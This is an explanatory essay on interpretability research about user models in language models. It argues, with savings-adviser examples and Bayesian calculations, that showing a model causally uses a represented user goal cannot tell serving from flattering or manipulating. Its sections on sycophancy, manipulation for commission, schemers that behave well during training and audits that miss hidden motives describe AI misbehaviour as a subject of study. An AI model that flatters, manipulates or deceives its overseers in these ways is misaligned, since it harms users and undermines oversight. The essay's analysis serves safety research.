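# Why a causally used model of the user does not by itself show a motive to serve the user

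## What it means for a language model to use a model of its user

In research on large language models, a *user model* is the information about the user's goals, beliefs, feelings and knowledge that a language model encodes while it processes a conversation. The part that encodes what the user is trying to get is the *represented user goal*. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, can read such goals out of several language models and edit them to change what those models write. A model's answers can depend on the represented user goal without the model trying to help the user. Whether it is trying to help depends on what it uses the information for, which most of the editing experiments were not designed to test.

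Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have finished a birdhouse for their mother's birthday. The message contains no request, but most readers would gather that the sender wants the birdhouse appreciated. If the birdhouse is going into a portfolio instead, the sender probably wants to hear about its flaws. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, ran messages of this kind through six open models and found that a simple classifier, given a model's internal state just before the reply, could tell the two cases apart 87 to 95 percent of the time.

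### Reading and editing what a model encodes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its *activations*, which later layers take as input. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses. Researchers look for a property such as "wants criticism" as a direction, a pattern spread over many entries, because the property usually has no entry of its own.

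A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect messages for which they know the answer, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer and one position. Then they fit a weight for each entry so that the weighted sum is high for one kind of message and low for the other, and test the result on new messages. Kwon's main experiment controlled carefully for wording. It used 120 messages about 60 objects, in which an opening clause stated whether the sender wanted praise or blunt criticism and the final sentences were identical. There were eight phrasings of each wish, and Kwon trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier given only the words scored 48 percent on the unfamiliar phrasing, no better than guessing. The probe, at layer 24 of a small Qwen model, scored 100 percent. The birthday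 and portfolio messages are weaker evidence, because the words alone were enough to get the answer right 65 percent of the time.

Kwon also probed two models as they were before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes were 99 percent accurate in both. So at least this representation did not come from training in how to treat users, and we can infer little from it about how the assistant will treat them.

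A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for caution. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, and even if it has detected the property itself, later layers may never use it. Viegas (2024) illustrated the first problem in a talk about probes for users' wealth. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and the probe predicts a wealthy user, it could be responding to the words rather than to an estimate of the person. Kwon's results illustrate the second problem. All six models encoded the wish for appreciation, yet three of them offered unsolicited feedback in 35 to 43 percent of their replies to people who wanted none.

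The stronger test is to change the representation and watch the output. *Steering* does this by adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α sets the steering strength. A common choice for v is the average activation over messages of one kind minus the average over messages of the other. That did not work in Kwon's case, but a direction taken from the probe's weights at a later layer did. Steering the small Qwen model along that direction raised the share of replies that respected the wish for appreciation from 65 to 98 percent. At that strength, however, steering could override a user's explicit request.

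*Activation patching* takes its replacement values from a real run of the model. Researchers would run the birthday message and the portfolio message, copy the activations at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and see whether the second reply changes from criticism to appreciation. If it does, the copied activations carried information that affects the reply when placed at that layer and position.

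Probing a model's activations and patching them can give conflicting results, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits language models' activations into separate features and reports a similar result. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

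A representation is *causally used* when changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes what the model does. The size of the change to the representation matters. Kwon's steering worked on models that often ignored the represented goal when not steered, so it showed that the direction *can* drive the reply, but gave less evidence of how much it ordinarily does. Patching avoids some of this difficulty because it inserts values from a real input. If removing a signal makes its influence disappear, that is also good evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

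### User models that researchers have found and edited

Work on editing user models goes back to Chen, Wu and colleagues' *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model, and built a prototype interface that let users see and change these estimates. They used separate probes for reading and for control. They also named two unwelcome uses of a user model: sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear, and sandbagging, or giving worse answers to users who seem less capable.

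A language model can be wrong about its user and still act on the error. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether its readings of a user model are correct by comparing them with what the language model's later answers assume about the user. For example, a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar may get the rate for the euro, which reveals a guess about where the user lives. The paper gets its readings from a second language model, which takes in the first model's activations and answers questions about them. On real conversations, these readings matched users' actual gender 61 percent of the time and the gender assumed in the first model's answers 73 percent of the time.

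Choi and colleagues also require control, meaning that if an edit changes the tool's reading of the user, the model's behaviour should change too. One version of their tool took activations from a single middle layer and another took them from every layer, and the two read the user about equally well. But when the researchers adjusted the activations until the single-layer tool reported a different user, the model often kept answering as if it had the original user. Edits made with the all-layer version were much better at changing the model's behaviour.

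In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the editing test into the search for the representation. They compressed the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits along directions in this compressed space changed 78 percent of the model's answers about the user to a chosen value, compared with 21 percent for edits of the same size to the raw activations and 13 percent for random ones. The edits also affected more than answers about the user. Lowering the inferred income shifted travel advice towards cheaper options, and changing the inferred intent from adversarial to benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98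 to 62 percent. However, the edits held the rest fixed only approximately, since an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped 37 percent of the answers about the others.

Removal experiments also provide evidence. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied five models and found an internal signal that tracked how much demographic hints changed each model's recommendations. Removing the signal for one hint could suppress that hint's influence, often more effectively than a written instruction to ignore demographics. How much this also disturbed the influence of other hints varied a good deal between models and attributes.

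Most of this work concerns who the user is. Less of it concerns what the user wants, and Kwon's study is the most direct. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses requests for revision, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". The model's activations during the revised reply differ from those during the first one. The method averages this difference over many of a user's past conversations and adds the result to the activations when the same user asks something new. The test used 40 simulated users, played by a language model, and topics absent from the earlier conversations. A second language model was given the user's profile and compared replies, but was not told which ones were steered. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a scale used in chess, from 1364 to 1605.

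Two controls show that the direction matters. Reversing its sign lowered the score by about 240 points in one setting, and using another user's direction lowered it by 32 to 72 points, depending on the setting. The second drop is small compared with the overall gain, which suggests that much of what the method captures is common to all the simulated users, though this control covered only five of them. The direction also comes from changes in the model's replies, so it may encode a style of answering rather than information about the person. The score measures what a user would prefer to read, and Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour sycophancy or unwarranted confidence.

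Nearly all of these experiments used open models, many of them small, because editing requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems. The public evidence about those systems is mostly behavioural. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the apparent user is a recognised AI researcher. This suggests that those systems use a model of the user, but it doesn't identify that model in their activations.

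### What the user model is for

A model's *motive* for an action is the outcome it chooses the action to bring about. We can identify the motive by how the model's choice would change if the action led to a different outcome. For example, a chess program sacrifices its queen to force checkmate, but keeps the queen if the position changes so that the sacrifice no longer leads to mate. Attributing this motive to the program doesn't require assuming that it feels anything.

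This way of speaking has a precedent in philosophy. On Daniel Dennett's view, as Wilder summarises it in *do llms have beliefs*, an entity has beliefs if treating it as a more or less rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Holmov and colleagues appeal to the same view when they write about a model's beliefs about its user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) steer what they call models' assumptions about users, and they say that "assumptions" is shorthand and implies no cognitive abilities. "Motive" is shorthand in the same sense, and it is open to doubt whether language models behave consistently enough for the word to apply.

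A user model could serve at least three purposes. Suppose the chatbot answers the portfolio message by saying that one of the birdhouse's roof joints is crooked.

The model is *serving* the user if it selects its actions because they advance the user's goal. In that case, it mentions the joint because repairing it would improve the portfolio.

A language model is *flattering* the user if it chooses its actions because the user will approve of them. Researchers call this sycophancy and mostly study it as praise or agreement, but criticism can flatter too. Someone preparing a portfolio will probably think well of a chatbot that points out flaws, and a model that mentions a flawed joint for that reason is flattering them.

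A language model is *manipulating* the user if it uses its user model to move them towards an outcome chosen for reasons other than serving them, by means that exploit their beliefs or weaknesses. Suppose the *operator* sells a carpentry course. The operator is the business that deploys the language model and writes its standing instructions, which the user does not see. The language model mentions the joint because the user is insecure about their workmanship and an insecure user is more likely to enrol. Manipulating the user in this way takes a good user model. *Language Models Model Us* says that deception, similarly, depends on a strong model of the listener and of what the listener will believe.

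Choi and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The rule works well for the carpentry course, since few people would endorse a remark once they knew it was meant to make them insecure enough to buy something. It is less useful for telling serving from flattering. The criticism of the crooked joint is fair either way, and a user who knew all about the birdhouse but not the model's reasons would be glad of it in both cases.

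Suppose researchers find that the model's activations represent the user's goal as "wants criticism". When they change this to "wants appreciation" without changing the user's message, the remark about the joint disappears from the reply. The model therefore causally uses what it encodes about the user's goal. Is it serving the user, flattering them or manipulating them?

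## Why causal use fits serving, flattering and manipulating equally well

The edit does not show which of the three motives the chatbot has, because it would have the same effect with any of them. This is easier to show in numbers with an invented case about money than with the birdhouse, because it is hard to say how much a remark about a roof joint is worth to anyone.

### A savings adviser with three possible motives

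Suppose a broker deploys an AI savings adviser. Users describe their situation, and the adviser works out whether they want safety or growth. G is its internal representation of this goal. The adviser then recommends either a deposit, which suits users who want safety, or a share fund, which suits those who want growth.

The broker could have ended up with any of three versions of this adviser. All three estimate G equally well and recommend the product with the highest predicted score. They differ only in what scores a point. The serving version scores when the product fits the user's goal, the flattering version when the user approves of the recommendation, and the manipulating version when the user buys, because a purchase brings the broker a commission, which is the same for both products. Users don't know about the commission and take the recommendation for disinterested advice, so the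 manipulating version makes its sales by exploiting a false belief.

Suppose also that users approve of or buy a product only if it fits their goal. The scores are then as follows.

| Version | What earns a point | Deposit / share fund when G is safety | Deposit / share fund when G is growth | Effect of editing G from safety to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | The product fits the user's goal | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Deposit changes to share fund |
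| Flattering | The user approves | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Deposit changes to share fund |
| Manipulating | The user buys | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Deposit changes to share fund |

Researchers take a conversation with someone who wants safety and change G to growth inside the adviser, without changing the user's message. The serving version switches to the share fund because it now estimates that the fund fits the user, the flattering version because it predicts that the user will like the fund, and the manipulating version because it predicts a sale. All three are wrong, because the user still wants safety and will neither like the fund nor buy it. But the adviser makes its recommendation before the user reacts, so the mistake doesn't show in what the researchers measure.

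Mixed motives give the same result. Write fit(a, G) for a quantity that is 1 if product a fits the goal and 0 if it does not. By assumption, approval and purchase both equal fit(a, G). An adviser that gives weight w₁ to fit, w₂ to approval and w₃ to a commission of size c therefore chooses the product with the highest value of

w₁·fit(a, G) + w₂·fit(a, G) + w₃·c·fit(a, G) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃c)·fit(a, G)

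As long as the total in brackets is positive, the product that fits always wins, whatever the proportions.

If researchers could change G and nothing else, they would know for certain that G drives the recommendation, but they still would not know whether the recommendation is meant to serve, flatter or manipulate the user.

Every user in this example gets a suitable product whatever the motive, but only because fit, approval and sales coincide. If the broker started earning more from the share fund, the manipulating version would have a reason to talk cautious savers into it, and the serving version would not.

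### What the edit does to the probabilities

Someone auditing the adviser would start with some opinion about its motive, and Bayes' rule determines how much the experiment should change that opinion. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand (the *prior*) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true (the *likelihood*).

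The auditor needs a fourth hypothesis, that the adviser encodes the user's goal but ignores it, perhaps recommending products by age instead. Suppose the priors are 0.4 for serving, 0.3 for flattering, 0.1 for manipulating and 0.2 for ignoring. If the adviser uses the goal for any purpose, an edit to the encoded goal should change the recommendation with probability 0.9, since some edits fail. If the adviser ignores the goal, the probability is 0.05, because the edit can change the recommendation by disturbing something else. The researchers make the edit, and the recommendation changes.

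| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Manipulating | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Ignoring the user's goal | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.73. The researchers have now nearly ruled out the hypothesis that the adviser ignores the goal. The probability that it serves its users has risen from 0.40 to 0.49, which is evidence of serving. But the probabilities that it flatters or manipulates them have risen by the same factor, about 1.23, so the result is equally strong evidence for those hypotheses. All three rose only because the probability that the adviser ignores the goal fell.

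The comparison between two motives is clearer in terms of odds:

odds after the edit = odds before the edit × (likelihood if serving ÷ likelihood if flattering) = 4/3 × 0.9/0.9 = 4/3

The odds of serving over flattering were 4 to 3 before the experiment, and they are still 4 to 3 after it. Repeating the experiment on other users and with other wordings wouldn't change them, since each repetition multiplies the odds by one again. If every repetition succeeded, the probability of ignoring the goal would shrink towards zero, and the probability of serving would rise towards 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, but never exceed it.

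The priors are invented, and an auditor could reasonably choose different ones. The argument depends on the equal likelihoods, which follow from assuming that users approve of and buy exactly what fits them.

The likelihood of 0.9 for manipulating assumes that a manipulating adviser works through the user's goal, but it might work through something else in the user model. An adviser that played on people's fear of missing out could sell the share fund to cautious and ambitious savers alike, and editing G would rarely affect its advice. If half of the manipulating advisers we consider possible were of this kind, the likelihood for manipulating would drop to about 0.48. The probabilities after the edit would then be 0.52 for serving, 0.39 for flattering, 0.07 for manipulating and 0.01 for ignoring the goal. So causal use of the goal can count slightly against manipulation in general, but not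 against manipulation that tailors its pitch to what the user wants. The ratio of serving to flattering remains 4 to 3.

### Responding to a variable and controlling one

The adviser example illustrates a general distinction in the theory of incentives. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the variables an agent has an incentive to respond to from those it has an incentive to control. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, which is relevant to the decision but not affected by it. Putting the lecture online can change attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer also has an incentive to control attendance.

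Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define both ideas using a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows showing what affects what. It contains a decision D, a utility U that the agent maximises, and other variables. A policy is a rule for choosing D from what the agent observes. A policy *responds* to a variable X if, in at least one situation, setting X to some value x changes the decision:

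D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here ε stands for all the background circumstances, D(ε) is the decision in those circumstances, and D_x(ε) is the decision after someone has set X to x. If every optimal policy responds to X, X has a *response incentive*.

An *instrumental control incentive* concerns what the decision achieves. Imagine that X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's real decision still had all its other effects. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X:

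E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on the agent's observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path D → X → U, in which the decision D affects X and X affects the utility U.

Editing G and watching the recommendation tests the first inequality, with G in place of X. G has a response incentive in all three versions of the savings adviser, because the adviser can earn a point every time only by following G. But the recommendation affects the score through fit in the serving version, through approval in the flattering version and through the purchase in the manipulating version. Because G is upstream of the recommendation and the motive is downstream, editing G may provide no evidence of which motive the adviser has.

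Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs for a content recommender that show the same thing in a more realistic setting. In one design, the system receives a reward for each click and uses a model of the user's opinions to choose posts. The posts influence those opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the opinions. It could show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The other design rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Both systems would still adapt their posts to the user, so a researcher who edited the stored opinions would probably see the posts change in both, even though only the first system has an incentive to manipulate the user.

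These definitions describe optimal policies for a known utility, so they are useful to a designer who is choosing what to reward. An auditor instead has to find out what a language model's utility is, if it has one, and the model may be far from optimal.

A recommender can look helpful or manipulative while pursuing the same objective, as an example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows. The user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches their preferred genre and anything addictive. The recommender gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The paper labels a policy of always showing the user's preferred genre "helpful" and a policy of showing everyone addictive content "manipulative". Users always watch under either policy, so both are optimal.

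Suppose researchers edit the recommender's estimate of the preference from comedy to drama. The "helpful" policy switches genre, which establishes causal use. Yet its utility depends only on whether the user watches, not on what the user prefers. The preference has no response incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because showing everyone addictive content is also optimal and doesn't depend on the preference. So a system can respond to what users want even when nothing in its objective requires it to. The edit has no effect on the "manipulative" policy, and an auditor who looked only for suspicious uses of the user model would find none there. Ward and colleagues instead test for intention by considering how the agent would act if an outcome of its actions were guaranteed.

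### Earlier versions of the same problem

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, distinguish two possible results of training. A model might *internalise* the objective its developers reward, and choose its actions to achieve it. Or it might only *model* that objective, and use accurate information about what the developers want to pursue something else. In both cases the information is inside the model and affects its actions, so finding it and showing that editing it changes those actions would not show which case is true.

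Even an adviser that serves the user has to model the user's goal, because goals differ between users and training can't build any single one into the adviser. At most, training could build in a disposition to advance whatever goal the adviser infers. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives an analogy, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Martin Luther studies the Bible because he wants to do what it asks. Blaise Pascal studies it equally carefully because he wants to stay out of hell. If someone altered a commandment in their copies, both men would behave differently, and you couldn't tell from the change why either of them was reading.

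Cotra (2021), in a guest post for the blog *Cold Takes*, sorts motives into three types that are close to serving, flattering and manipulating. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by interviews and work trials. Saints want to look after the child's interests. Sycophants want to keep the child happy in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. A competent candidate of any type would find out what the child wanted and act on it during the trial.

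One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser too. An AI adviser that gets high approval when its customers make a lot of money may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the money disappears. Until then, its record could look better than that of an adviser that sincerely tried to help its customers. Cotra also describes schemers, which understand that developers are training them and behave well so that they can pursue another goal later. The manipulating version of the savings adviser doesn't need such a plan, because a score that depends on sales is enough to produce it.

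*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) offers a more exact precedent for the contrast between serving and flattering. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions about the vault. Developers would like the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. The two give identical answers wherever people can see for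 themselves what happened.

The human simulator resembles the flattering adviser because its answers follow what the evaluator will accept. The Alignment Research Center, which published that report, later considered a remedy very close to a test of causal use. Developers would reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, on the theory that an honest reporter has to consult that state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers, to pick one of several stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

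The edit to the savings adviser is a more demanding test than this. The recommendation has to change in a particular direction, to the share fund for growth and to the deposit for safety. A system that used G only as a source of random numbers would not do that reliably. The edit therefore rules out arbitrary uses of the user's goal, but not sensible uses for a purpose other than serving the user.

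### Does training for helpfulness make serving more likely?

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so when a chatbot acts on what its users want, a motive to serve them may seem a more natural explanation than a motive to flatter or manipulate them.

Cotra describes optimists who expect that the easiest well-performing model for training to find will roughly embody what the developers intended. For example, they think that rewarding honest answers to questions people can check will probably produce a model that also answers honestly when people are confused or mistaken. Pessimists expect training to find schemers more easily and regard saints as unnatural. Cotra observes that most people's arguments about this rest on intuitions that are hard to spell out.

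She illustrates the difficulty with an image classifier. Developers train it on red objects of a certain shape, all labelled "thneebs", then show it one object with the right shape but the wrong colour and another with the right colour but the wrong shape. People tend to choose by shape, while neural networks usually choose by colour. Both rules fit every training example, so the examples don't show that the network's choice is wrong. Similarly, if users approve only of products that fit, "recommend what fits" and "recommend what the user will approve of" earn the same reward.

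Real evaluators also make mistakes, and training on those mistakes favours flattery. Christiano and colleagues point out that when the people who label the training data get an answer wrong, the human simulator matches their label and the direct translator does not, so training favours the human simulator. Training a savings adviser on users' ratings would likewise favour flattery whenever someone gave a high rating to a product that was bad for them.

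In general, training gives more reason to doubt that a model is manipulating the user than that it is flattering them. Ratings directly reward approval, but ordinary training for helpfulness doesn't reward earning a broker's commission. A model could still pursue a commission if the operator's standing instructions call for it, because models also learn to follow those instructions.

Whichever side is right, the argument from training concerns the priors. Suppose an auditor accepts it and starts from 0.70 for serving, 0.15 for flattering, 0.05 for manipulating and 0.10 for ignoring the goal. After a successful edit, the probability of serving is 0.77, which is more reassuring than 0.49. But the edit leaves the odds of serving against flattering unchanged at 14 to 3. An auditor more impressed by raters' mistakes might have started at 3 to 4 and would have stayed there. Neither auditor has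 learned anything from the experiment about which motive the adviser has, because training history doesn't change how likely each version is to switch products when G changes.

### Does simplicity count against manipulation?

A manipulating adviser seems to need everything a serving adviser needs, plus a goal of its own and some reasoning to connect that goal to the rest. If training tends to find simple solutions, this extra complexity should make a manipulating adviser a less likely result.

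A questioner raised almost the same point during *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk about models that protect a hidden goal by behaving well in training. The speaker replied that such a model needs more computation but is not more complex. He treated a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Any model that performs well on difficult tasks needs the first two, whatever its motive, so the difference in complexity comes from the objective. An aligned model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, must specify what the developers want, which may be complicated, whereas a deceptive model can have a very simple objective and work out what the developers want while it is running.

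Similarly, the savings adviser may need a more complicated objective to serve the user than to make a sale. A sale is easy to specify, but whether a product suits someone depends on their other savings, when they will need the money and how they would handle a loss.

If training favours quick computation, it favours serving the user over manipulating them. According to the talk, such training would count against a deceptive model, which has to take extra steps to get from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave as the developers wish. The manipulating adviser also has an extra step, from the user's goal to a prediction about what the user will buy. It is unclear how much simplicity and speed each matter in practice, and the speaker says researchers understand these tendencies of training poorly. The talk also assumes that models fully understand what their developers want, which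 is a strong assumption about any present chatbot.

Simplicity may not favour serving over flattering either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. When the reward comes from users' ratings, seeking reward is nearly the same as seeking approval. But according to the talk, a model is unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, since that signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. This objection is weaker against flattery, because a user's approval is a familiar fact about a person and much easier to specify than a quantity in the training software.

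An auditor who fully accepts the simplicity argument against manipulation might cut the prior for manipulation from 0.10 to 0.02 and add the difference to the prior for serving. This would raise the odds of serving against manipulating from 4:1 to 24:1. The whole increase comes from the simplicity argument, and a successful edit to G does not change the odds further.

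## Separating what the user wants from what will please the user

To get evidence about whether the adviser is motivated to serve users or to flatter them, an auditor needs a case where the two motives lead to different recommendations. The savings example had no such case, because its users approved only of products that fit their goals. The auditor should test the adviser on users who would approve of a product that doesn't fit their goals.

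Suppose a user wants safety, wrongly believes that the share fund is safe, and likes people to agree with them. An adviser who wants to serve this user will recommend the deposit, because it fits the user's goal, while one who wants to please them will recommend the fund.

### Two edits and four kinds of user

A single conversation like this proves little, since an adviser that recommends deposits to everyone would also make the right recommendation. The auditor therefore varies what the user wants separately from which product the user believes will provide it. The belief determines which recommendation the user will approve of.

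| What the user wants | Product the user believes fits | Serving adviser recommends | Flattering adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Deposit | Deposit | Deposit |
| Safety | Share fund | Deposit | Share fund |
| Growth | Deposit | Share fund | Deposit |
| Growth | Share fund | Share fund | Share fund |

The motives give different answers only in the two middle rows, where the user is mistaken. Write p(g, b) for the share of conversations in which the adviser recommends the share fund to users who have goal g and believe that product b fits it. The auditor then compares two averages:

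goal effect = ½[p(growth, deposit) − p(safety, deposit)] + ½[p(growth, fund) − p(safety, fund)]

approval effect = ½[p(safety, fund) − p(safety, deposit)] + ½[p(growth, fund) − p(growth, deposit)]

The goal effect measures how much the recommendation changes when the user's goal changes and the product they would approve of stays the same. The approval effect measures how much the recommendation changes when the product they would approve of changes and their goal stays the same. A purely serving adviser has a goal effect of 1 and an approval effect of 0, and a purely flattering adviser has 0 and 1. A motive's *signature* is a pattern like this that the motive predicts for a set of edits and another motive does not.

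Most real systems would probably fall in between. If an adviser recommended the fund in 5, 60, 35 and 95 percent of conversations, going down the rows of the table, its goal effect would be 0.325 and its approval effect 0.575. It would respond to both, but more to approval.

Two advisers can have the same averages but differ in the four separate figures. An adviser that tosses a coin to decide whether to serve or flatter the user scores 0.5 on both effects. So does one that recommends the fund only when the user both wants growth and already believes in the fund, which might be caution about selling shares to doubtful customers. In the middle rows, where only one of the two conditions holds, the first adviser recommends the fund half the time and the second never does.

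A user's stated belief can also change a model's answer when the model has no motive to please, because the user may know something the model does not. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore studies how conformity varies with the model's own uncertainty. Researchers can also use only questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion, or keep the belief the same and change only how much the user likes agreement. For example, a user who believes in the fund but enjoys being proved wrong gives the adviser the same evidence as one who believes in it and resents correction. A flattering adviser has much less reason to recommend the fund to the user who enjoys being proved wrong.

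### Why this does not separate flattering from manipulating

The manipulating adviser in the example earns the same commission on either product, so it recommends whichever one the user is more likely to buy. A user who wrongly believes the fund is safe will buy it. The manipulating adviser therefore makes the same recommendation as the flattering one in all four rows.

After the successful edit to G, the probabilities were 0.49 for serving, 0.37 for flattering, 0.12 for manipulating and 0.01 for ignoring the user's goal. Suppose that, when a user wants safety but believes in the fund, a serving adviser recommends the deposit with probability 0.9, a flattering or manipulating one with probability 0.1, and one that ignores the goal with probability 0.5. If the adviser recommends the deposit, the probability of serving rises to 0.89. The odds of serving against flattering were 4 to 3, and no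 number of edits to G could change them. The recommendation raises them to 12 to 1.

If the adviser recommends the fund instead, the probability that it is serving the user falls to 0.10, while the probability of flattering rises to 0.67 and of manipulating to 0.22. The odds of flattering against manipulating stay at 3 to 1 whichever product it recommends. An auditor who concludes from the fund recommendation that the adviser is merely a flatterer overlooks the probability of manipulation, which has nearly doubled.

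An adviser that manipulates users could also look like one that serves them. If the broker earned more from deposits, the adviser might talk the mistaken user into the deposit for the commission. But it would then also push deposits on users who want growth, so the auditor needs both middle rows.

### Experiments that change the user's opinion

The closest experiments change the user's opinion while keeping the question the same, which *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes as one of the usual ways to measure sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models of similar size multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average (range 46.6 to 95.1 percent). These figures include questions that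 the models could not answer anyway, and following the user's suggestion on those is not clearly flattery.

Two variations help separate approval from evidence. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, a professor's opinion should have counted for more than a beginner's, but within any one model the user's claimed expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percent. Changing who held the opinion had a larger effect. Agreement was on average 13.6 percent higher when the user held the belief than when "they" did. An absent third party can't reward the model for agreeing, so this difference looks like an effect of approval. The expertise result is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues found that the models' activations for beginners, intermediates and experts almost coincided. The models may not have registered the credentials at all.

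The researchers also patched activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting activations from the run without the opinion cut agreement by 36 percent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 percent. But they patched the last of the model's 32 layers, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result shows little about how the opinion affected the answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied an earlier stage of the process. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to influence the model's activations at the end of the prompt around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onwards. A few attention heads, which move information between parts of the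 text, carried the opinion to the end of the prompt. Replacing the output of four of these heads with their output from a run without the opinion reduced agreement with the wrong answer from 100 to 13.5 percent.

Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same whether the user named the wrong answer or only described it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and some of the other heads appeared to suppress the model's original answer. An auditor who finds an edit that removes the effect of a stated opinion therefore can't assume it will also remove the effect of vague disapproval.

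Finding the attention heads that carry the user's opinion does not show that a model is flattering the user. An adviser that serves the user also has to register the user's mistaken belief in the fund to correct it. The wrong answers are evidence of flattery if we assume that a person asking an exam question wants the right answer. Both studies assume that goal and never vary it, so they measure an approval effect and leave the goal effect unknown.

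Even the wrong answers could arise without the model pursuing anyone's approval. In ordinary text, an answer that someone has just stated often comes up again, so a model could have learned to repeat it. Chen and colleagues found that seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were already among its ten strongest before assistant training. That training more than doubled the average effect of the top heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer, but left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged. We would expect this if training on users' ratings rewards deference, but also if training strengthened a habit of repetition for some other reason.

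### Separate directions for separate behaviours

If flattery had its own direction in a model's activations, an auditor could look for it there and skip the behavioural test. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues come nearest to finding one in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025). They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and varied whether the user's claim was true. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is *sycophantic agreement*, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 is *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

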